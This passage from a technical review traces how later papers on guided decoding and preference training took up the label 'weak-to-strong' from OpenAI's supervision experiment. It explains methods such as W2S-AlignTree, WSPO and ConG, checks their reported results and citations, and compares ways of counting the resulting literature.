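| Purpose | Mainly cheaper alignment | Supervising systems that people struggle to judge |
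| Ancestry | Earlier work on rewriting and refining answers | Partly a 2018 proposal for training strong models with weak experts |

Ji and colleagues cite a clear precedent for rewriting, "Small language models improve giants by rewriting their outputs", which Giorgos Vernikos and colleagues posted in May 2023. The first version presents the training experiment as a round of iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that Paul Christiano and two co-authors described in 2018. A helper improves a model's output, the model learns to produce the improved output by itself, and the cycle repeats.

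Ji and colleagues tested whether a second round would help by having Aligner correct the trained students' answers. At all three sizes, these corrected answers were still less helpful than Aligner's first-round corrections.

The rewriting method counts as *idea borrowed*. The training experiment comes closer to *template borrowed* than anything in the papers on jailbreaking, search or extrapolation, but it falls just short because it has no ceiling.

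### From the title to an appendix

As with ExPO, the published paper's title no longer contains "weak-to-strong". The NeurIPS 2024 version has the subtitle "Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct". An earlier revision already had this subtitle. That revision dates from 21 May 2024 or later, because it converts annotators' wages into dollars at that day's exchange rate.

The abstract of that revision does not contain the words "weak" or "strong". The label remains in the heading of an appendix, "Application: Weak-to-Strong Correction via Aligner", which covers the training experiment. The label fits there because that experiment is the part of the work that most resembles OpenAI's. However, the appendix's results table compares the students only with their earlier answers and omits the less flattering comparison with their supervisor.

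The first version also overstates OpenAI's results. Ji and colleagues write there that weak supervision can even beat training on correct labels, but the strong models that Burns and colleagues trained on weak labels usually closed only part of the gap to strong models trained on correct labels.

Ji and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues only once in the main text of the NeurIPS paper, when they credit Aligner with "achieving robust weak-to-strong generalization" because it can refine answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter model. This applies OpenAI's term to a rewriting method that does not train the larger model. In another experiment in the main text, a model does learn from Aligner's corrections, becoming safer and more helpful over three rounds, but Ji and colleagues present this as a way to improve reinforcement learning and do not call it weak-to-strong.

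## Decoding methods of 2025 and 2026 that carry the label

By 2025, researchers could have picked up the phrase "weak-to-strong" from OpenAI's paper or from any of the decoding papers that had used it since. New methods kept using the label, and their reference lists are some evidence of where each use came from.

In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a method from 2025, a small model writes the opening of the answer. *W2S-AlignTree*, also from 2025, uses the small model only to score what a large model has written.

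### A small model writes the opening

In *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a small model tuned on human preferences starts the answer and a large untuned model finishes it.

The idea came from an experiment on more than 700 prompts, each with a good answer. Song and colleagues kept the first 100 tokens of each good answer and had untuned large models write nine other openings. The large models assigned the good opening only a middling likelihood, yet it tended to lead to a better answer. As the models were given more of a good answer, the rest became more predictable to them, and most of that change came near the start. A large model therefore seems to need help mainly with choosing the direction of an answer.

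The method has four steps:

1. The small model drafts an answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. The large model reads the draft, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each drafted token.
3. At each position, the software averages the probabilities of the last six tokens, using the geometric mean.
4. At the first position where the average reaches 0.8, the software discards the rest of the draft and the large model continues from there.

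In symbols, the switch comes at the first token *k* for which

$$\left[\prod_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \pi_{\text{large}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]^{1/w} \ge \gamma, \qquad w = 6,\ \gamma = 0.8$$

Suppose the large model gives six drafted tokens the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.95, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their geometric mean is 0.798, just too low for a switch to the large model. If the next token has a probability of 0.95, it replaces the 0.9 at the start of the window. The mean rises to 0.805, and the large model takes over. The averaging prevents a single easy token from triggering the switch on its own.

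The small model, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama that Song and colleagues tuned with direct preference optimization on answers to about 31,000 prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and accuracy on school math problems. The best rival method on AlpacaEval puts carefully written example answers in the prompt.

| Large model | AlpacaEval, alone | Best rival | Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Mathematics, alone | Mathematics, Weak-to-Strong Decoding |
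|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5% | 7.8% | 20.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5% | 9.8% | 23.7% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3% | 9.0% | 23.3% | 82.6% | 85.5% |

Aligner, the rewriting method, reached only 4% to 5% on the same models. The new method also took about as long per token as the large model alone.

The main comparison doesn't include Pilot-3B alone, so it doesn't show whether the combination beats Pilot-3B. Stricter switching rules, which make Pilot-3B write more of the answer, raised the AlpacaEval score considerably. In a sample of 100 answers, 57 switched to the large model only after Pilot-3B had begun a detailed answer. Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval may therefore come from Pilot-3B's text. On mathematics, the large model took over sooner, and its accuracy depended mostly on its own ability.

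"Weak" again means small. Pilot-3B was the better aligned of the two models, and some of its training answers came from tuned models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues cite neither Burns and colleagues nor the paper on weak-to-strong search. Only one title in their references contains the label, and it belongs to a paper on a training method, which they list among other ways of fine-tuning. They also compare their method with cascade reward sampling, and the paper that introduced it cites both the jailbreaking paper and weak-to-strong search, so they could easily have taken the label from earlier work. But the name also describes their method literally, because the weak model writes first and the strong one second. The verdict is *name shared*.

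### A tree search scored by a small pair

*W2S-AlignTree*, from November 2025, builds directly on weak-to-strong search. It uses the same log-probability difference as its score but replaces chunk-level beam search with a tree search, which keeps every branch and can return to drafts that beam search would have permanently dropped for scoring lower than others.

The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is an unfinished answer, and each branch adds a chunk of text. The search repeats four phases:

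1. *Selection.* Starting from the prompt, the software follows the most promising branch at each fork until it reaches a node with no branches.
2. *Expansion.* The large model writes several new chunks from that point, which become new nodes.
3. *Evaluation.* The small pair scores the text up to each new node.
4. *Backpropagation.* The software passes the scores back up the tree, so that each earlier node carries the best score found beyond it.

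The selection phase has to balance branches that already look good against branches that the search has barely tried. It ranks them by

$$R(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(\text{parent})}}{1+N(s)}\,\bigl(1 + w\,H(s)\bigr)$$

*R* is the best score found so far, *P* is the probability the large model assigned to the chunk, and *N* is the number of visits. *H* is entropy, which measures the large model's uncertainty by how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The constants *c* and *w* control how much the search explores.

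Suppose the search has visited a fork nine times. The first branch has a score of 2.0 and eight visits, and the second has a score of 1.5 and one visit. If we ignore entropy and set *c* = 1 and *P* = 0.5 for both, the first branch gets 2.0 + 0.5 × 3/9 ≈ 2.17 and the second gets 1.5 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 2.25. The search therefore tries the second branch next, despite its lower score.

The researchers pass back the maximum score because a search for text needs only one good answer. Programs that play games such as Go usually average the results beyond each position, partly because an opponent will reply. When the researchers averaged the scores in their text search, the reward for Llama-3-8B's summaries fell from 2.18 to 1.46.

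Once the search ends, the pair of small models scores the complete answers from the best branches, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The main text gives this score as one log-probability divided by the other. Because log-probabilities are negative, maximising that ratio would favour text that tuning had made less likely. The pseudocode subtracts one from the other, as is usual, so the formula is probably a misprint.

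The abstract of *W2S-AlignTree* reports that the method raised Llama-3-8B's performance on summaries from 1.89 to 2.19, a gain of 15.9%. All the guided methods in the paper's results table used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, and a separate reward model scored the summaries.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-*N* | Chunk-level beam search | *W2S-AlignTree* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
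| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

The starting figure of 1.89 is the score for chunk-level beam search, the older method by Zhou and colleagues. Llama-3-8B scored 1.57 without guidance. The tree search scored 0.30 higher than beam search and 0.62 higher than the unguided model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, beam search did slightly better than the tree search.

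The tuned GPT-2 scored only 0.12 on summaries, so it was a weak guide for that task. For film reviews, the researchers also tuned several of the large models directly, which gives a rough ceiling. Llama-3-8B scored 4.78 with the tree search and 4.82 with direct tuning. The researchers report no such comparison for summaries, where the label fits better, and no PGR for either task.

### Who gets credit for the score

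An appendix to *W2S-AlignTree* describes the score as "derived from the Weak-to-Strong Generalization paradigm", but the main text starts from the reward formula of preference training, for which it cites a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. It splits the reward into a sum over tokens and only then replaces the large tuned and untuned models with a pair of small ones.

Only that last step involves a weak model, and Mitchell and colleagues had taken it before OpenAI's paper appeared. *W2S-AlignTree* cites neither their paper on emulated fine-tuning nor the paper on proxy-tuning, so a reader who relied on its references could easily conclude that the score originated with OpenAI.

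The researchers cite Burns and colleagues for an early attempt to align strong models with weaker supervision. They cite weak-to-strong search on the value of unfinished answers and as a baseline. They also write that the strong model can "steal" preferences from the weak one, which recalls the subtitle of *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, "Stealing reward from weak aligned model". Their references include that paper, which trains a model on the same signal.

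The label therefore probably reached them both directly and through later work. They credit OpenAI with the idea of weak supervision, so the verdict is *idea borrowed*, but their attribution of the score is second-hand and wrong.

### The label in 2026

Some papers of 2026 use "weak-to-strong" for a test condition. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses it for an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model guides models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the smallest guided model is the same size as its guide. The guided 70-billion-parameter model won 82.5% of comparisons against a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, and a directly tuned version won 82.0%. The tuned version serves as a ceiling, which few of these decoding papers provide.

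Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the label in a similar way in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They train a value model to estimate the eventual reward of a partial answer, then use its estimates to adjust a language model's probabilities for the next token. They make this adjustment only where the language model's entropy is above a threshold. They usually use two models of the same size. When a 4-billion-parameter value model guides a language model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, they call this the "Weak-to-Strong (W2S) setting" and cite Burns and colleagues.

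Hu and colleagues also cite weak-to-strong search, but only for a baseline and its sampling settings. They refer directly to OpenAI when they use the label, but they use it as earlier decoding papers had, to mean a smaller model guiding a larger one at run time. They also apply it to Nudging, an earlier method in which a small tuned model supplies the next token wherever a large model's prediction is uncertain, although the title of the Nudging paper doesn't include the label.

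Even the meaning of "weak" is uncertain here. The value model has 4 billion parameters, but it was trained on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is as large as one of the two models that the value model guided.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, from September 2026, is a clearer case of indirect transmission. It attributes what it calls the "Weak-to-Strong Guidance principle" to four papers from 2024 and 2025 on steering models during decoding, and it does not cite weak-to-strong search. It separately cites Burns and colleagues at OpenAI for the use of small models to supervise large ones in scalable oversight, which is just enough to classify the link as *idea borrowed*.

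| Paper | What it cites Burns and colleagues for | Cites weak-to-strong search? | Likely source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Not cited | No | Unclear, possibly plain description |
| *W2S-AlignTree* | Aligning strong models with weaker supervision | Yes, for theory and as a baseline | OpenAI and later papers |
| Hu and colleagues | A small model guiding a larger one | Yes, as a baseline | OpenAI by citation, decoding papers by meaning |
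| *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* | Scalable oversight | No | Earlier decoding papers |

Researchers still did not always use the label. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) studied small models guiding larger ones, but called the subject "inference-time alignment" in their title and abstract. They cite neither OpenAI's paper nor weak-to-strong search, although they cite its successor from the same laboratory. A search for the label would miss their work, which contains some of the best evidence on whether such guidance is reliable.

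### When a small guide helps

Gan and colleagues tested Nudging with nine models on six benchmarks and found that results varied widely with the guide. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 11 of 100 school mathematics problems on its own, 27 with Qwen3-1.7B as its guide, and 59 with the smaller Gemma-3-1B. When one Qwen model guided another, guidance failed on all six benchmarks. Differences in vocabulary did not explain the pattern.

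Guidance also tended to work worse when the small model intervened more often, especially on more than about 20% of tokens. This correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues suggest that the small model often performs poorly at the same points as the large model, and that its bad suggestions leave the large model with confusing text to continue, which raises the large model's uncertainty again and triggers another intervention.

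Capping interventions at 15% lowered the mathematics score for all four pairs tested, in one case from 67% to 58%, because the cap removed good suggestions along with bad ones. Frequent intervention therefore looks more like a result of a poor guide than the cause of the failure. Gan and colleagues proposed blending the two models' probabilities according to the models' confidence. The largest improvement, reported in their abstract as 50%, was a rise from 10% to 15% on a sample of 100 prompts. On full test sets, blending raised scores by at most two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

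The instruction-following results in *W2S-AlignTree* also depend on the guide. The researchers used two pairs of small models to guide eight large models and scored the answers with two reward models, which gives 16 comparisons for each pair. With a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, the tree search beat the unguided model in all 16. With a pair of 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, it lowered the score in three. Chunk-level beam search lowered the score more often, in five comparisons with the Llama pair and 11 with the Qwen pair.

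One possible reason is that tuning had changed the small Qwen model less, raising its own score from one reward model by 0.23, compared with 1.46 for Llama. The signal consists entirely of what tuning changed, so it is weaker when the tuned and untuned models behave alike.

In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, the guide is a network with only 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token the large model proposes. Its measured entropy was close to the maximum for a two-way choice on most tokens, meaning that it gave accepting and rejecting roughly equal probabilities. The existing method nevertheless used the guide at every step.

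They therefore let it intervene only when it was fairly confident and the token was an informative word, such as a noun, not a word like "the". This skipped about half the steps. On AlpacaEval, selective guidance beat constant guidance by an average of 4.9 points (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost) across five large models. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the timing of the interventions matters.

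On three safety benchmarks, selective guidance produced answers that were more harmful than those from constant guidance in nine of 15 comparisons, mostly with Mistral models, though it usually made up for this by being more helpful. A developer who uses the guide mainly to prevent harmful answers might reasonably prefer constant guidance.

Hu and colleagues usually got their best results by steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering every token sometimes made answers worse. When the value model was smaller than the model it guided, the best share was often lower.

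These percentages are hard to compare with the 20% figure from Gan and colleagues, because Nudging replaces tokens and a value model only shifts their probabilities. It is more useful to compare which model's uncertainty determines when the guide is used. Nudging and the method of Hu and colleagues use the guide when the large model is uncertain, whereas *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* withholds guidance when the guide is uncertain. If both models tend to be uncertain at the same points, checking only the large model will bring in the small one where it can add little.

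Weak-to-Strong Decoding doesn't check the guide's confidence either. Replacing Pilot-3B with an ordinary tuned Llama of the same size reduced the gain on AlpacaEval. Song and colleagues advise against using a particularly weak guide, since a nonsensical opening would mislead the large model.

### The case for the wider usage

Researchers who use the label for decoding have a reasonable argument. Where only weak supervision is available, OpenAI's experiment uses it during training and a guided search uses it at run time. *W2S-AlignTree* describes the two approaches as complementary. It adds that a small model takes fewer resources to align and that a search can adapt to a new task without retraining the large model.

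The mathematics of preference training supports this view. One formula describes the optimal tuned model, which training aims to produce and guided decoding tries to imitate. The same log-probability difference can rank candidate answers during a search or serve as the reward in a training run. If "weak-to-strong" refers to the source of the supervision, whether a developer uses it during training or decoding is a practical choice.

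The appendix to *W2S-AlignTree* goes further and offers a proof that the weak signal is a valid substitute for the strong one. It assumes that the small tuned model's probability for any answer is proportional to the ideal large model's probability raised to some power *a*, and that the same holds for the two untuned models. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y|x)} = a\,\log\frac{\pi^{*}_{\text{large}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{large, untuned}}(y|x)} + \text{constant}$$

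Because *a* is positive, both sides rank the answers in the same order, so the answer the small pair ranks highest is also the best by the true reward. The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the small models rank every possible answer exactly as their large counterparts would. The researchers allow for small errors, but Burns and colleagues were interested in supervisors that make large ones.

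Selective guidance better supports the wider use of the label. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used let a student model depart from its weak labels. Selective guidance similarly lets the large model depart from its guide at run time when the guide's confidence is low, which weak-to-strong search did not allow.

The similarity is limited because the large model overrides the guide only when the guide is uncertain, so the guide's confident mistakes go uncorrected. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* acknowledges that the supervisor's ability affects the whole system's performance, and describes this as a limitation of "all weak-to-strong generalization paradigms". OpenAI had introduced the term for students that outperformed their supervisors.

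## Training a strong model on the difference between two weak ones

Guided decoding needs the small models every time the large one runs. Training the large model on the small pair's signal lets it run without them. The strong model also learns from the weak one, as it did in OpenAI's experiment but does not in the decoding methods.

Two papers with "weak-to-strong" in their titles train a strong model on the difference between two weak ones. In one, the strong model learns to copy a change in probabilities, while in the other it learns from text that the two weak models generated.

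### Copying the change that tuning made

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (WSPO), by Wenhong Zhu and colleagues, appeared in October 2024 and in the proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The method builds on the reward formula from preference training. Suppose a weak and a strong model should maximise the same reward, with drift penalties β_weak and β_strong. The best strong model is then

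$$\pi^{*}_{\text{strong}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{strong}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{weak, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{weak, untuned}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\beta_{\text{strong}}}{\beta_{\text{weak}}}$$

With γ = 1, this is the formula for emulated fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues approximated it at run time, while WSPO trains the strong model to approximate it. Taking logarithms and leaving out a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt gives the basic loss:

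$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{strong}}(y|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{weak, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{weak, untuned}}(y|x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Training uses answers from a fixed dataset only to compare how much their probabilities have changed under each model, not as examples for the strong model to imitate. If tuning made an answer four times as likely under the weak model, it should become four times as likely under the strong model when γ is 1, and 16 times as likely when γ is 0.5.

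The main result is on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Model | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Weak model (1.5 billion parameters), before tuning | 2.4% |
| Weak model, after tuning | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, before preference training | 39.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, direct preference optimization | 39.3% |
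| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, WSPO | 49.6% |

Zhu and colleagues also report a length-corrected win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They describe an "amplification effect", in which the strong model gains more from the signal than the weak model did. They say they cannot explain this effect.

On Arena-Hard, the effect may come partly from measuring gains in percentage points. The weak model gained 1.6 points and the strong one 9.9, but a model that starts out winning 2.4% of comparisons can improve a lot without gaining many points. The weak model's odds of winning rose by a factor of about 1.7 and the strong model's by about 1.5, so there is no amplification when gains are measured in odds.

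### Letting the weak pair write the training data

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first posted in October 2025, uses the same kind of pair to write answers. The method, ConG, has four steps:

1. The researchers tune a weak model with direct preference optimization and keep the untuned version.
2. The two versions together write an answer to each prompt by contrastive decoding.
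3. The strong model learns to reproduce these answers through ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers call the result ConG-S.
4. The fine-tuned strong model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and a round of direct preference optimization teaches it to prefer the weak pair's answers to its own.

Li and colleagues had contrasted a large model with a small one. Here the two models are the same size and differ only in their tuning. The score for each token simplifies to

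$$\log\pi_{\text{weak, tuned}} - (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{weak, untuned}}$$

Token scores depend only on the tuned model when α = 1 and only on the log-probability difference when α = 0. The researchers set α to 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, and chose the highest-scoring token at each step.

They argue that lowering α raises the reward implied by the pair. Their proof contains an algebraic slip, and the result can fail when the software samples tokens at random. It holds for each individual token when the software always picks the top-scoring one, as it did in their experiments.

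The strong model doesn't help write this data, so the data can contain the weak model's factual errors. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the small pair with α = 0.5 still writes "Sydney". WSPO would avoid that mistake because the subtraction cancels it, as in guided decoding.

ConG did little damage to the strong model's existing abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school math problems fell from 80.4% to 80.2%, while fine-tuning on the weak model's ordinary answers cut it to 75.3%.

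The next table gives the average of four win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2.0 and two from Arena-Hard. The weak models have 3 billion parameters.

| Model or training method | Qwen2.5, 3B to 7B | Llama 3, 3B to 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model after tuning | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Strong model before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the tuned weak model's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning with OpenAI's confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
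| WSPO, modified | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| ConG-S | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG | 52.7 | 41.6 |

(The paper prints 29.6 for the tuned Llama model, but its four scores average 31.3.)

The most informative comparison is between ConG-S and fine-tuning on the tuned weak model's ordinary answers. Both train the strong model on text from weak models and differ mainly in how the weak models generated it. Contrastive decoding added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. GPT-5 gave lower scores than the original judge but ranked the methods in the same order.

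The ConG paper replaced the answers in WSPO's dataset with ones the weak model had written, so that every method would rely on the weak model alone. The paper acknowledges that this lowered WSPO's results, so the low scores are not a failed replication.

The word "weak" also needs qualifying, because in both families the tuned weak model scored higher than the strong model did before training. The researchers had tuned the weak models on preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as large as the bigger of the two students, although the abstract presents weak-to-strong training as needing no explicit reward model.

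### Each paper lacks a different part of the template

| Test | WSPO | ConG |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cites Burns and colleagues as its inspiration | Cites them for the founding result and two baselines |
| Roles | The weak pair's probabilities train the strong model | The weak pair's text trains the strong model |
| Measure | Includes a directly tuned strong model, but no PGR | Reports the weak model's score, but no ceiling or PGR |
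| Purpose | Transferring alignment from a small model to a large one | Training models that people can no longer supervise well, and saving annotation |
| Ancestry | Preference training and emulated fine-tuning | Contrastive decoding and direct preference optimization |

Both papers pass the roles test, which most of the decoding methods fail. WSPO lacks the first part of the template because, as Zhu and colleagues note, it does not use the weak model's output as labels. ConG does use weak labels, which are written answers, but it has no ceiling. The researchers could have made one by tuning the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on the reward model's preferences, as they had done with the small models.

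WSPO's results show why the ceiling in a PGR has to be a real upper limit. The tuned weak model scored 4.0%, the directly tuned strong model 39.3% and WSPO 49.6%, which gives a PGR of 129%. But the strong model scored 39.7% before any preference training, slightly higher than after direct tuning, so the PGR would be 101% without any weak supervision.

Both count as *idea borrowed*. ConG comes close to *template borrowed*, about as close as the training experiment in *Aligner*, and falls short for the same reason.

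These two papers are harder than the earlier cases to classify as either influenced by Burns and colleagues or only sharing the name. The log-probability difference and contrastive decoding that provide the training signal come from work on steering, not from OpenAI. But Burns and colleagues did supply the aim of training a strong model that surpasses its weak supervisor, so the shared name is not a coincidence.

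ConG also works when one model takes both the weak and strong roles. Used this way, it raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's average from 22.8 to 45.5. The gains tended to be larger when the weak and strong models were closer in size.

### The decoding and training lines merge

By 2026, researchers were treating guidance and training as two uses of the same signal. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The large model writes its own solutions, and the change in the small model's log-probabilities from before to after that training shows which tokens to encourage. The ideal result has the same formula as WSPO's, apart from notation.

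In one experiment, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The 7-billion-parameter student started higher, at 56.7%. Training it to imitate the small model lowered its score to roughly 50%, but training it on the difference between the small model before and after reinforcement learning raised its score to 63.1%. The paper's headline result, a rise from 48.3% to 58.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, is a less clear case of a student surpassing its supervisor because that student started below its supervisor.

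In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same objective as Feng and colleagues but do not call it weak-to-strong. In their related work, they group Feng and colleagues' method with proxy-tuning and WSPO as ways of reusing what one model learned to improve another. They describe it as concurrent work and say they developed their own method independently. The two papers appeared in the same month, so the label "weak-to-strong generalization" reflects how Feng and colleagues framed their work more than what the algorithm does.

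Some of the same researchers then tested which differences are worth transferring. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used various pairs of models to train Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 18.4% on eight sets of mathematics problems. Training on the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning raised the average to 45.3%. Training on the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one raised it only to 21.9%. The results also depended on which model was being trained. Differences from Qwen3 models did little for the older Qwen2.5 models and sometimes made them worse, though using a Qwen2.5 model as the "before" half of the pair partly fixed this.

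Wu and colleagues divide the student's gain by the gap between the two models in the pair. This ratio resembles a PGR but has no upper limit. In one case, the gain was 25 points and the gap was 5.4, for a ratio of 4.6. They also cite Burns and colleagues for the claim that on-policy distillation usually needs a much stronger teacher, which is an odd use of that paper.

A difference in size between two weak models is sometimes useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the larger model's answers. Its average over 11 benchmarks matched that of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to choose the preferred answers. Size may have been a better guide to quality here because the training signal was whole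 answers rather than token probabilities.

### Cheaper alignment and supervision beyond understanding

These methods arguably solve a different problem from OpenAI's. Burns and colleagues were concerned with models whose work people cannot judge. The WSPO experiments had good supervision, which the researchers applied directly to the strong model for comparison. Feng and colleagues say they want to avoid repeating compute-heavy reinforcement learning on every new large model. They report that 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors.

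Other papers on weak supervision divide between the same two motives. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents weak-to-strong alignment as a problem that arises when models outperform humans. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali et al., 2026) values weak models as cheap annotators, and reports better results with 20% of the human annotations than standard training achieved with all of them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* gives both motives, noting that human supervision becomes insufficient once models surpass experts and that reliable annotations are expensive.

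The researchers could reply that OpenAI's experiment was also a simulation, on tasks with known correct answers. A method developed to save money can still be useful where correct labels do not exist. Geng and colleagues suggest one such use, in which people compare pairs of human-level answers and a superhuman model learns from the difference. The people would only have to recognise the better of two answers they can understand.

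This reply works better for Geng and colleagues' method than for WSPO. A person can rank two answers but can't supply the probability of each token before and after training, so WSPO's weak model can't stand in for a human supervisor as the weak model in OpenAI's experiment did. It is instead an intermediate step, in which people would align a small model whose answers they can check, and developers would then transfer the change to a strong model whose answers people can't check.

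For that to work, the small pair's signal has to stay reliable on text that neither small model would have written. Feng and colleagues found signs that it may not. When they trained a student on the first 2,000 tokens of its own solutions, it averaged 48.8% on two years of the AIME competition. Training on 6,000 tokens moved the student further in the direction the small pair favoured, but it scored only 45.6%. They suggest that the later parts of a long solution are less familiar to the small models, and that the difference between their log-probabilities there is large but unreliable.

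## What the drift does to counts of the literature

People usually measure how much research followed OpenAI's experiment by counting papers with "weak-to-strong" in their titles or keywords, papers that cite Burns and colleagues, or papers that a survey lists under the topic. These three counts can differ widely in this literature. The jailbreaking paper uses the phrase in its title but doesn't cite Burns and colleagues, and other papers repeat the experiment without mentioning it in their titles.

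A title search is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it works only if researchers who do similar things use the same words. A citation count works only if researchers cite the work they build on and make most of their citations for that reason. A survey's list is usually more careful because somebody has read the papers, but it depends on how the survey defines the topic and soon goes out of date.

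### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how well a search works:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers found}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers}}$$

Suppose a search returns 20 papers, 15 of them relevant, and misses another 10 relevant ones. Its precision is 75% (15 of 20) and its recall is 60% (15 of 25). A broader search would probably raise recall and lower precision.

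Both measures depend on what counts as relevant. One simple standard is the roles test, under which a paper is relevant if a weak model's output, including probabilities, trains a strong model. The table compares this test with four other rules on 17 papers, each of which cites Burns and colleagues or has had the label in its title or subtitle.

| Paper | Label in first title | Label in current title | Cites Burns and colleagues | Weak output trains strong model | PGR or ceiling |
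|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, jailbreaking | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, extrapolation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ji and colleagues, correction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues, decoding | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *W2S-AlignTree* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues, image guidance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
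| Bai and colleagues, image generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lang and colleagues, selective training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues, safety and law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
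| Wen and colleagues, automated research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues, model similarity | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, policy differences | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Papers counted** | **14** | **12** | **13** | **9** | **9** |

Some entries are judgement calls. Ji and colleagues' paper passes the training rule only because of the experiment in its appendix. The jailbreaking paper nearly passes the last rule, but fails because Zhao and colleagues did not treat their comparison model as a ceiling.

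A search of current titles finds 12 papers, six of which train a strong model on weak output, so its precision is 50%. The table has nine such papers, so the search's recall is 67%. Searching the original titles adds one relevant paper and one irrelevant one, so precision stays at 50% and recall rises to 78%.

The citation rule does better, with 69% precision and 100% recall. The perfect recall is misleading, though, because the table includes only papers with the label or the citation. It omits, for example, a paper by Fu and colleagues, who trained large models on nearly the same signal that a paper with the label used that same month.

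A title search has a much lower precision, 33%, if only papers that reuse the full template count. Six papers pass both of the last two rules, but *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* does not use the weak model's output as labels. That leaves five that reuse the full template, and only four of those have "weak-to-strong" in their titles.

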